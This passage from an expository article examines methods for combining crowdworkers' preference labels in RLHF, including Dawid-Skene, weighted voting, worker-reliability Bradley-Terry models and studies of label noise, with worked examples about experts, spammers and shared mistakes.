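For brevity, this example assumes that A and B are equally common and that each worker is equally accurate on both, so one accuracy figure replaces the error table. In the first round, the pharmacist matches the majority on nine of the ten items and each layperson matches it on seven. This gives the pharmacist a weight of 2.20 and each layperson a weight of 0.85. On item 10, the pharmacist's weight exceeds the laypeople's combined 1.69, so the label changes from A to B, which has an estimated probability of 62%. The other labels stay the same.

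In the second round, the pharmacist matches the new labels on all ten items and each layperson matches them on six. An accuracy of 100% would give the pharmacist infinite weight, so the laypeople could never overrule her. A developer can prevent this by capping estimated accuracy at, say, 95%. Her weight is then 2.94 and each layperson's is 0.41. Item 10 remains B, now with a probability of 89%, and the procedure stops because no label has changed.

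The estimated probability rose from 62% to 89% without any new evidence. Once the procedure had settled on the pharmacist's label for item 10, it counted that label as further evidence of her accuracy. If she had misread the item, the procedure would have overturned a correct majority and then raised the probability of the wrong label. The original Dawid-Skene method is more cautious because it carries the probabilities forward instead of rounding each one to a definite label. Its estimate for item 10 would rise from 62% to 75% in the next round. Sinha and colleagues introduced the rounding to make the method faster.

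A full error table is useful when a worker's mistakes go mostly in one direction. Suppose a worker flags half of the harmful answers she sees but only 2% of the harmless ones. Her "harmful" label is strong evidence because she gives it 25 times as often to harmful answers as to harmless ones. Her "harmless" label is weak evidence because she gives it only about twice as often to harmless answers as to harmful ones. A single accuracy figure would give both labels the same weight. But a full table requires more data, because it contains two independent numbers per worker when there are two possible labels, and 20 when there are five.

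The labels alone also can't show whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. Workers who are each right 70% of the time would produce the same patterns of agreement as workers who are each right 30% of the time on items with the opposite answers. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, resolve this by assuming that the average worker is right more than half the time. This is usually reasonable for a whole dataset, but it doesn't help with the misleading tenth of items in the mixture above. The procedure would start with wrong labels on most of those items and count the pharmacist's correct answers as errors.

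### Spammers and specialists

Gao and Zhou give one case in which the Dawid-Skene model beats majority vote and another in which it loses. In the first, a few experts are always right and everyone else is a spammer who guesses at random. The guesses roughly cancel out, but in a crowd of n workers they typically leave one side ahead by about √n votes, so majority vote is reliable only if there are more than √n experts. If 10 of 100 workers are experts, the majority is still wrong on about 15% of items. With only three experts, it is wrong on about 38%.

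The Dawid-Skene model can identify the experts because they always agree with one another, while a spammer agrees with any other worker only half the time. Gao and Zhou proved that the model's error rate falls exponentially as the number of experts grows, even when majority vote is no more accurate than a coin flip.

The proof requires far more data than a preference dataset contains. For 100 workers, it requires roughly 117,000 items, each labeled by every worker. It also uses a starting point that fails when the two labels are equally common, as they are when developers shuffle pairs of answers. Developers can start from majority vote instead, but its accuracy is close to chance when only a few workers are experts. The method can work with less data, but without the proof's guarantee.

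In the second case, workers are experts on different subjects. Half are right 80% of the time on one type of item and guess on the other, while the other half have the opposite strengths. One type is much rarer than the other. The model gives each worker a single accuracy for the whole dataset, so it rates the experts on the rare type as little better than spammers and ignores their labels on the only items where they are more accurate than the others.

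Gao and Zhou showed that adding workers doesn't solve this problem for the Dawid-Skene model, while the error rate of majority vote falls exponentially. Majority vote benefits because the half who guess cancel out and the experts on each item tip the balance. The advantage appears only in large crowds, however. Suppose ten workers, five of each kind, label a dataset in which 1% of items are about medicine, and the model has estimated their average accuracies correctly:

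| Items | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene model |
|---|---|---|
| Common type (99%) | 84% right | 94% right |
| Medical (1%) | 84% right | 50% right |
| All | 84% right | 94% right |

The Dawid-Skene model is ten points better than majority vote overall, but its medical labels are no better than coin flips. Majority vote would need about 60 workers per item to match it overall. A developer who compared the two methods on a random sample of items would choose the Dawid-Skene model and probably never notice that it had discarded the pharmacists' knowledge.

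Correcting for these differences by estimating each worker's accuracy separately for each subject requires enough labels from each worker in each subject. MultiPref's workers supplied about 184 labels each, so if 1% of its items were medical, a typical worker would have judged about two of them. Gao and Zhou suggest that a model could instead estimate which type of expert each worker is, but they leave open whether this can be proved to work.

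### Tests outside language-model training

Researchers have mostly compared voting rules on tasks with known answers. Sinha and colleagues used seven older datasets, including questions about sentiment in text and objects in images. Their Fast Dawid-Skene algorithm was clearly more accurate than majority vote on most of them, but slightly less accurate on BM, a set of 1,000 two-choice questions.

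The differences were much larger in He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to sort 3,177 fragments of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as "method" and "finding". Each fragment received 20 labels through a basic interface and 20 through a more advanced one, and a biomedical expert supplied the correct answers. The researchers also dropped weak workers as they went, after labelling ten abstracts in each batch themselves to check the work. They then ran eight methods with and without the labels of workers they had dropped:

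| Method | Basic, all workers | Basic, dropped workers excluded | Advanced, all workers | Advanced, dropped workers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 47.7% | 52.2% | 44.2% | 49.0% |
| M-MSR | 43.6% | 44.3% | 42.8% | 46.7% |
| Dawid-Skene, full error table | 54.9% | 60.4% | 55.5% | 63.7% |
| GLAD | 60.8% | 61.6% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| MACE | 67.5% | 67.5% | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| Dawid-Skene, one accuracy per worker | 66.3% | 67.1% | 51.7% | 81.5% |

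This crowd resembled Gao and Zhou's spammers, since most workers were right only 20 to 30% of the time and guessing among five categories would give 20%. Majority vote did poorly, but M-MSR, a more complicated method that also estimates workers' skills, did worse in every column. The simplest Dawid-Skene model had the best result of all, but excluding dropped workers raised its score with the advanced interface by 30 points.

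He and colleagues suggest that the simpler model suits small datasets because it has less to estimate. They also acknowledge needing the expert's answers to find the best combination of method, interface and exclusions. A developer without those answers couldn't have known that one version of the Dawid-Skene model would reach 81.5% and the other 63.7%.

GPT-4 alone was right 83.6% of the time. With GPT-4 added to the crowd as one more worker, the simpler Dawid-Skene model reached 87.5%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these figures are little guide to how a crowd would compare with a current model. They do show that adding weak workers to a stronger judge can improve accuracy if the method gives each a suitable weight.

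Simulations favour the Dawid-Skene model partly because researchers can generate labels that fit its assumptions. The 2026 study *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* simulated workers sorting products, with three, five or seven votes per item. The full model beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points, but by about three when no simulated worker was deliberately misleading.

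A simpler weighted vote, which scored workers by their agreement with the consensus, barely improved on majority vote. With three votes per item, the two methods gave identical results. Each worker cast one of the three votes that determined the consensus used to score her, and that consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items, so good and bad workers got nearly equal weights.

### Preferences about robots and social questions

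Two other studies come closer to preference data, though neither used a language model's answers. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, simulated people who watched pairs of short clips of a walking robot and chose the better one. Their method measures how strongly each pair of workers agrees beyond chance. If errors are independent and the two choices are equally common, this agreement is proportional to

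(2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two workers' accuracies. Two workers who are right 90% of the time get 0.64, two who are right 60% of the time get 0.04, and a mixed pair gets 0.16. From the full table of pairs, the method extracts the set of weights that best accounts for all the agreement at once (the leading eigenvector, in mathematical terms). A 90% worker gets about four times the weight of a 60% worker, which in the example of the pharmacist and two laypeople is enough to let her decide.

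Chhan and colleagues tested weighted voting on 300 simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people, most of whom made errors on 15 to 40% of comparisons. The weighted vote was more accurate than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. It helped most when error rates varied widely within a crowd. Robots trained on the weighted labels performed better in a crowd where weighting reduced errors by about four points, but differed little where the two methods produced similar labels. The method requires every person to label every pair, which almost never happens in preference datasets.

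Another experiment shows that weighting can treat a difference in taste as an error. Eleven simulated people wanted a robot to run forward, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the method gave the two groups clearly different weights, separated at around zero. Chhan and colleagues present this as a way to detect a minority with different preferences. But a developer who used the weights only to combine labels would give the four people little or no say, or even count their votes in reverse, although they had made no mistake.

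In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by predicting the spread of people's opinions instead of one correct label. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to use an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions on social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. They then used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method averaged the answers and adjusted the result towards the usual pattern. The other trained a small neural network, which could learn, for example, that one worker was harsher than most.

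With answers reduced to two options, the network needed about 17 workers to match the average of 18 workers' answers. It needed 44% fewer workers than averaging on a five-point scale and 54% fewer on the 11-point scale. A harsh worker's habits show in how low her ratings are, and reducing them to "yes" or "no" removes most of that information.

Kagrecha and colleagues argue that developers could use the same approach in RLHF, because workers often say how much better an answer is but developers keep only which one won. When they changed their measure of success to resemble the training of a reward model, the network still needed 29% fewer workers on a five-point scale. They calculate that a developer with 10,000 items could collect 160,000 scores instead of 200,000, including the extra scores needed to train the network. But this estimate comes from questions about social attitudes, and they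 didn't train a language model to check it. All 39 workers also answered every question, while preference workers usually judge only a small part of a dataset.

### Tests on language-model data

There is less evidence from language-model data, and much of it uses language models as the voters. *SkillAggregation* (2024) combined the verdicts of several AI judges on three tasks. The Dawid-Skene model and other weighted methods beat majority vote on all three, but the gains were smallest on Chatbot Arena, where the judges tried to predict which chatbot's answer people preferred. *Beyond Majority Voting* had groups of language models vote on several datasets, including the preference dataset UltraFeedback. The best results usually came from rules that used more information than the vote counts, and these rules also beat the Dawid-Skene model.

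These results may not carry over to crowdworkers, because a language model can judge every item in a dataset without getting tired. This gives a weighted method far more labels from each voter.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of the human workers behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref's workers averaged 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. If these scores were true accuracies, weighting votes by reliability could matter. The majority vote of three workers who were right 80%, 65% and 50% of the time would be correct 72.5% of the time, less often than the best worker alone. But weighting would not help three workers at 70%, 65% and 60%, because any two of them should outweigh the third.

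MultiPref has no verified answers, so a low score could reflect either frequent errors or unusual tastes. Some workers scored below 0.4, which would be worse than chance on a two-way choice. The paper attributes these scores mainly to workers having labelled too few items for a stable estimate.

None of these studies compared voting rules on human preference labels with independently verified answers, so we don't know how many wrong labels a weighted vote would fix in a dataset such as MultiPref, or how many correct labels it would overturn.

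### When a plain majority is reasonable

Majority vote is a sensible choice when workers are about equally good. A screening test that removes people who guess makes the remaining workers more equal, and weighting their votes may then improve the results little. Majority vote is also easy to explain, and any user of the dataset can reproduce it from the vote counts.

Majority vote can also be safer than weighted voting when each worker has labelled only a few items. Suppose three workers are each right 70% of the time, which makes their majority right 78.4% of the time. If a developer tests them on 20 items with known answers, each has about an 11% chance of getting at least 17 right by luck. That score would give a worker enough weight to overrule two colleagues who scored 70%, and the group's accuracy would fall to 70%. With 200 test items each, such a mistake would be very unlikely. Accuracy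 estimates based on unverified labels are even less certain.

Even with plenty of labels, a developer needs a reason to trust the model of workers' errors. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that workers err independently, but workers who copy from the same chatbot make the same errors. Two copiers agree on every item, while two careful people who are each right 80% of the time agree on only 68%. With enough copiers in the crowd, the model could rate them as the most accurate workers. Majority vote doesn't protect against copying either, but it at least doesn't give the copiers extra weight.

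## Reward models trained on one label per item

When only one worker judges each pair of answers, as with most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT, the developer cannot take a majority vote. The reward model still combines the workers' choices because it fits one set of scores to all of them.

### One set of scores for everyone

Liu and colleagues show that the simplest reward model is a logistic regression. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama), and the reward model learns a weight for each number and scores the answer by the weighted sum. All items and workers share these weights, so a label on one question about children's medicine also changes the scores of answers to similar questions. If the model represents a thousand pairs identically, one label on each has the same effect as a thousand labels on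 a single pair.

For such a group of pairs, the gap in scores that fits the labels best is

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of labels that favour one kind of answer. Unlike a majority vote, this keeps the size of the margin as well as the winner.

Suppose one kind of answer deserves a score two points higher than another, so careful workers choose it 88% of the time. If 30% of the labels are coin flips, its share falls to

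0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.767

and the learned gap shrinks from 2 to about 1.2. The better answer still comes out ahead. Coin flips favour neither side, so with enough data they can shrink a gap but can't reverse it. They do make the data less informative. On close pairs, the developer would need about twice as many labels to establish the order with the same confidence.

Coin flips shrink large gaps the most:

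| True gap | Better answer's share, all careful | Share with 30% coin flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 59% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 1.64 |

However bad an answer is, it is preferred in at least 15% of the labels, so the learned reward gap can never exceed about 1.73. The reward model therefore scores a dangerous answer not much lower than a mediocre one. If every gap shrank by the same factor, the developer could compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour, but the shrinkage is uneven, so no single adjustment corrects it.

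Workers who share a mistake cause a different problem. Suppose one answer about the painkiller gives a wrong dose in fluent, confident prose and the other gives the right dose plainly. Laypeople make up 70% of the workers and pick the fluent answer 80% of the time. The other 30% are experts, who pick the right answer 95% of the time. The right answer then wins

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.425

or 42.5% of the labels, and the reward model scores it about 0.3 points below the wrong one. More labels from the same workers would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order. Taking a majority vote of five workers on each item would make matters worse, since the vote would be right only 36% of the time. To restore the right order, experts would have to supply more than 40% of the labels.

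If the developer uses this reward model, reinforcement learning will teach the language model to write more answers of the fluent, wrong kind.

A single score for everyone can also misrepresent how divided people are on questions of taste. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes collecting one worker's choice per pair as the convention, and tests how well a widely downloaded reward model reflects the preferences of a wider population. For 150 pairs of answers, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates on prompts with a single correct answer, but only 0.57 on prompts with several.

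Padmakumar and colleagues then retrained the model to separate the scores more when opinion was likely to be one-sided. Collecting more human labels would have cost too much, so they took ten judgments from a Llama model on each training pair and used the split to estimate how divided people would be. The correlation rose to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and barely changed on the others. However, the test measured correlation with the average of three people's guesses about public opinion, and only 44 of the prompts had a single correct answer.

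### A reliability number for each worker

A developer who knows which worker gave each label can add one term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(worker s prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_s(r_A − r_B)))

Here β_s is the reliability of worker s. A worker with a value of 1 follows the usual formula, one with a value of 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative value tends to choose the worse answer.

Another version, which goes back to a 2013 method called Crowd-BT, gives each worker a probability q of reporting the choice that the usual formula predicts and a probability 1 − q of reporting the opposite. Someone who guesses on 30% of items has a q of 0.85, because half of her guesses are right by luck. The two versions give similar results on close pairs but not on obvious ones:

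| Gap in scores | Worker with β = 0.5 picks the better answer | Worker with q = 0.85 picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 66% |
| 2 | 73% | 77% |
| 6 | 95% | 85% |

The first worker has trouble seeing small differences but rarely misses a big one, which is how a reader with limited knowledge might behave. The second makes mistakes however obvious the answer is, as an inattentive worker would.

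Without worker identifiers, a developer can't estimate the true reward gap between two answers or how often workers guess. Suppose the better answer wins 77% of the labels on some kind of item. The gap could be 1.2 with every worker careful, or 2 with 30% of the workers guessing on everything. With identifiers, the developer could see whether every worker chose the better answer about 77% of the time, or whether most chose it 88% of the time and the rest 50%. But identifiers only show differences between workers. If the gap were 2 and every worker guessed on 30% of items, each would still choose the better answer about 77% of the time, as careful workers would with a gap of 1.2.

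Workers also have to judge overlapping kinds of item, because a worker's choices depend only on her reliability multiplied by the gap. If a worker judges only poems and her choices split 73 to 27, she could have a reliability of 1 on pairs with a gap of 1, or a reliability of 0.5 on pairs with a gap of 2. If a second worker judges the same kind of poem and her choices split 88 to 12, the gap is the same for both workers. The log-odds of their choices are about 1 and 2, so the second worker is twice as reliable as the first.

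*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves that this reasoning extends to a whole dataset if chains of shared comparisons connect all the workers and all the things they compare. With one label per item, no two workers judge the same pair, so the proof doesn't apply. The reward model's shared weights still connect workers who judged similar items, but Hosseini and colleagues say this helps training without guaranteeing that it finds the right values.

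As with the Dawid-Skene model, researchers can't tell from the labels alone whether most workers are right. The formula makes the same predictions if the sign of every score and every reliability is reversed, so researchers have to assume that reliable workers outnumber those who consistently prefer the worse answer.

### When one number is too few

Using a single reliability number per worker can also give experts' labels too little weight. Suppose a tenth of the items pair a fluent wrong answer with a plain right one, with the same laypeople and experts as before. On the other items, everyone chooses the better answer 90% of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled labels scores the fluent answer higher on that tenth and the better answer higher on the rest. Laypeople then agree with the model on 89% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8), and experts on 81.5% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05).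 A method that rates workers by how well their choices fit the scores would rate the experts lower and give their labels less weight, including on the items where only they usually choose the right answer.

Workers rarely judge enough items in one subject for a developer to estimate their reliability in that subject. Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent reliability for future work. They describe a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues that accounts for it, but it uses a trusted set of labels to choose between versions of the model. For medical items, someone would still have to find a pharmacist to provide those labels.

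Another option is to learn a separate reward model for each worker. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version that describes answers by the same features for all workers but gives each worker personal weights, so one person can care more about brevity and another about warmth. It also considers grouping similar workers when individuals have supplied too few labels. This approach suits differences in taste, but it could mislead when workers differ in knowledge, because it would treat the errors a worker misses as part of her taste.

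### Tests with real and simulated workers

Two recent methods estimate scores and workers' reliabilities together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, alternate between estimating each worker's reliability from the current scores and updating the scores from those reliabilities. They tested the method on real crowdworkers' judgements of which of two photographed people looked older or which of two passages was harder to read. Hosseini and colleagues trained neural reward models for simulated robots, using simulated workers who each labelled different pairs.

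| Test | Workers | Result without worker reliability | Result with worker reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejole and colleagues, age in photographs | 4,091 real people, 250,249 comparisons | 79.0% of pairs in the right order | 79.2% |
| Shejole and colleagues, reading difficulty | 624 real people, 11,763 comparisons | 68.0% of pairs in the right order | 69.6% |
| Hosseini and colleagues, robot arm sweeping an object into a hole | Four simulated, one of them always reversed | Close to zero success, or about half the new method's rate with the best rival | About 85% success |
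| Hosseini and colleagues, running robot | Four simulated, one of them always reversed | At most 570 points | About 800 points |

The method had little to correct in the data from real workers. The photograph dataset already excluded the worst workers, those who failed on pairs with a large age difference. On reading difficulty, the older Crowd-BT scored 70.0%, slightly better than the new method. The new method's main advantage on these data was speed. It processed the photographs in about 7 seconds, while Crowd-BT took 138.

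The benefits of estimating each worker's reliability became clear only when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the photograph data. Some chose at random, some always clicked on the same side, and some reversed the right answer. As spammers rose to 44% of the crowd, the plain Bradley-Terry model's performance fell substantially, while methods that estimated reliability declined much less. In fully simulated data where no workers reversed the right answer, the plain model was more competitive, and estimating reliability could slightly hurt performance when there were few labels. A developer who has screened workers well and has only a few dozen labels from each might gain nothing from estimating reliability.

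The method is also not yet suited to chatbot data. It gives every photograph or passage its own score, which works because each photograph appeared in about 55 comparisons. A chatbot's answer may appear in only one, and the method can't score an answer that nobody has compared. Shejole and colleagues leave extending the method to RLHF for future work.

Hosseini and colleagues' reward models can score new cases, and no two workers label the same pair, which makes the set-up more like a preference dataset with one label per item. Yet their largest gains depend on workers who consistently pick the worse option, and such workers may be rare. Their labels are very informative once the method learns to reverse them. In one test with few labels, a simulated robot scored 533 when the crowd included a reversed worker and 263 when a worker who chose at random replaced her. When the unreliable worker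 on the robot-arm task only guessed, all the methods learned and the differences between them narrowed. A real worker might consistently reverse her labels if she was asked to pick the more harmful reply and thought she should pick the less harmful one, but most careless or uninformed workers would not.

The simulations also show that the method depends on most workers being reliable. It found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable workers and one reversed worker, but got the direction backwards in every run with one reliable worker and three reversed. It also had to start with all scores equal or nearly equal. When training began from large random scores, it found the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable workers and one reversed, because early training reinforced whichever direction the random scores happened to favour.

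*RE-PO* brings the idea to language models. During training, it estimates the chance that each label is correct from the worker's reliability q and the probability P that the language model currently gives to the worker's choice:

chance the label is correct = Pq / (Pq + (1 − P)(1 − q))

It then trains the model towards both the worker's choice and the other answer, in proportion to these chances. Suppose a pharmacist with an estimated reliability of 0.8 picks the right dose, but the model has learned from laypeople and gives her choice a probability of only 10%. The formula puts the chance that she is correct at 31%, so her label pushes the model mostly towards the wrong dose. Her label would push it mostly towards the right dose only if her estimated reliability were above 0.9.

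*RE-PO* reports gains of up to 7.0 percentage points over standard training methods on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test in which a language model judges the answers. It also reports clear gains from training on MultiPref, which was labelled by real workers. However, higher scores from an AI judge are not evidence that the answers became more accurate. The proof that the method finds workers' true reliabilities assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences perfectly, in which case it would have little to learn from the workers' labels.

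Other methods weight individual judgments. Hosseini and colleagues write that reliability-aware preference learning (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2025) estimates how reliable each judgment is and weights the reward model's training accordingly. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* also adjusts training to how much workers agree on an item, and reports better results than widely used methods. Measuring agreement requires several labels per item, so a developer who bought only one per item can't make this adjustment.

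### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can also measure the effect of wrong labels by adding them deliberately. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They trained a large reward model on the original human labels and treated its preferences as correct. They then generated pairs of answers with a smaller language model, labelled the pairs with varying shares of errors, and trained the smaller model on them. They used the large reward model to measure how often the smaller model's answers after training beat its answers from before.

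Each additional ten percentage points of wrong labels reduced the win rate by less than ten points, up to an error rate of about 30%. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, the rate expected if workers guessed on 90% of the items. At 50%, the labels contained no information and training made the model slightly worse.

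The experiment used small models that are now well out of date. The large reward model provided both the correct answers and the scores, so the experiment measured how well a model can recover another model's preferences from faulty labels, not how satisfied people would be with its answers.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of labeling error. They reversed a fixed share of labels at random, made mistakes more likely when the two answers had similar scores, or added random errors to the scores before choosing the winner. At the same error rate, all three did about equal harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate matters more than the type.

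That conclusion holds only for errors of these types. Below a 50% error rate, all three leave the better answer more likely to win on every kind of pair, as the coin flips did in the first example. None of them resembles the second example, in which most workers prefer the wrong answer. The same overall error rate can have very different effects:

| | Wrong labels on ordinary pairs (90% of items) | Wrong labels on fluent wrong answers (10% of items) | Wrong labels overall | What the reward model learns |
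|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 15% | 15% | 15% | The right order on both kinds |
| A mistake most workers share | 10% | 57.5% | 15% | The wrong order on a tenth of items |

Newer work has begun to drop the assumption that errors are equally likely on every item. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that methods for cleaning preference data often make this assumption and so miss the complexity of judgments about language. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues propose a training method in which the chance of a reversed label depends on the item. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* found that, in simulated control tasks, a leading method for handling unreliable labels learned much less well in some cases where errors depended on particular features of what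 the workers saw.

Random label flips are a reasonable imitation of a worker who clicks without reading or presses the wrong button, but they imitate missing expertise poorly because it produces patterned errors. People in Hosking and colleagues' and Wen and colleagues' experiments made more mistakes when a wrong answer sounded confident or was well argued. A reward model can learn to reward those features. Unfamiliarity with the guidelines should also produce patterned errors.

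The usual estimates of how many preference labels are wrong don't distinguish these cases. *RE-PO* cites Gao and colleagues as saying that 20 to 40% of pairs may be corrupted or inconsistent. But in their list of error rates, only the range of 19 to 37% on MT-Bench comes from human workers. The other rates are for AI judges and reward models. Even if 30% of labels were truly wrong, a developer couldn't predict what a reward model would learn without knowing whether the errors were scattered or concentrated on particular kinds of answer.

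To measure the harm from workers making the same mistakes as one another, a researcher could train two reward models on questions with verified answers. The first would learn from real workers' labels, one per item. The second would learn from the correct labels after the researcher had reversed some at random, matching the share the workers got wrong. If the first model did worse on new questions, the difference would show how much harm the shared mistakes cause.
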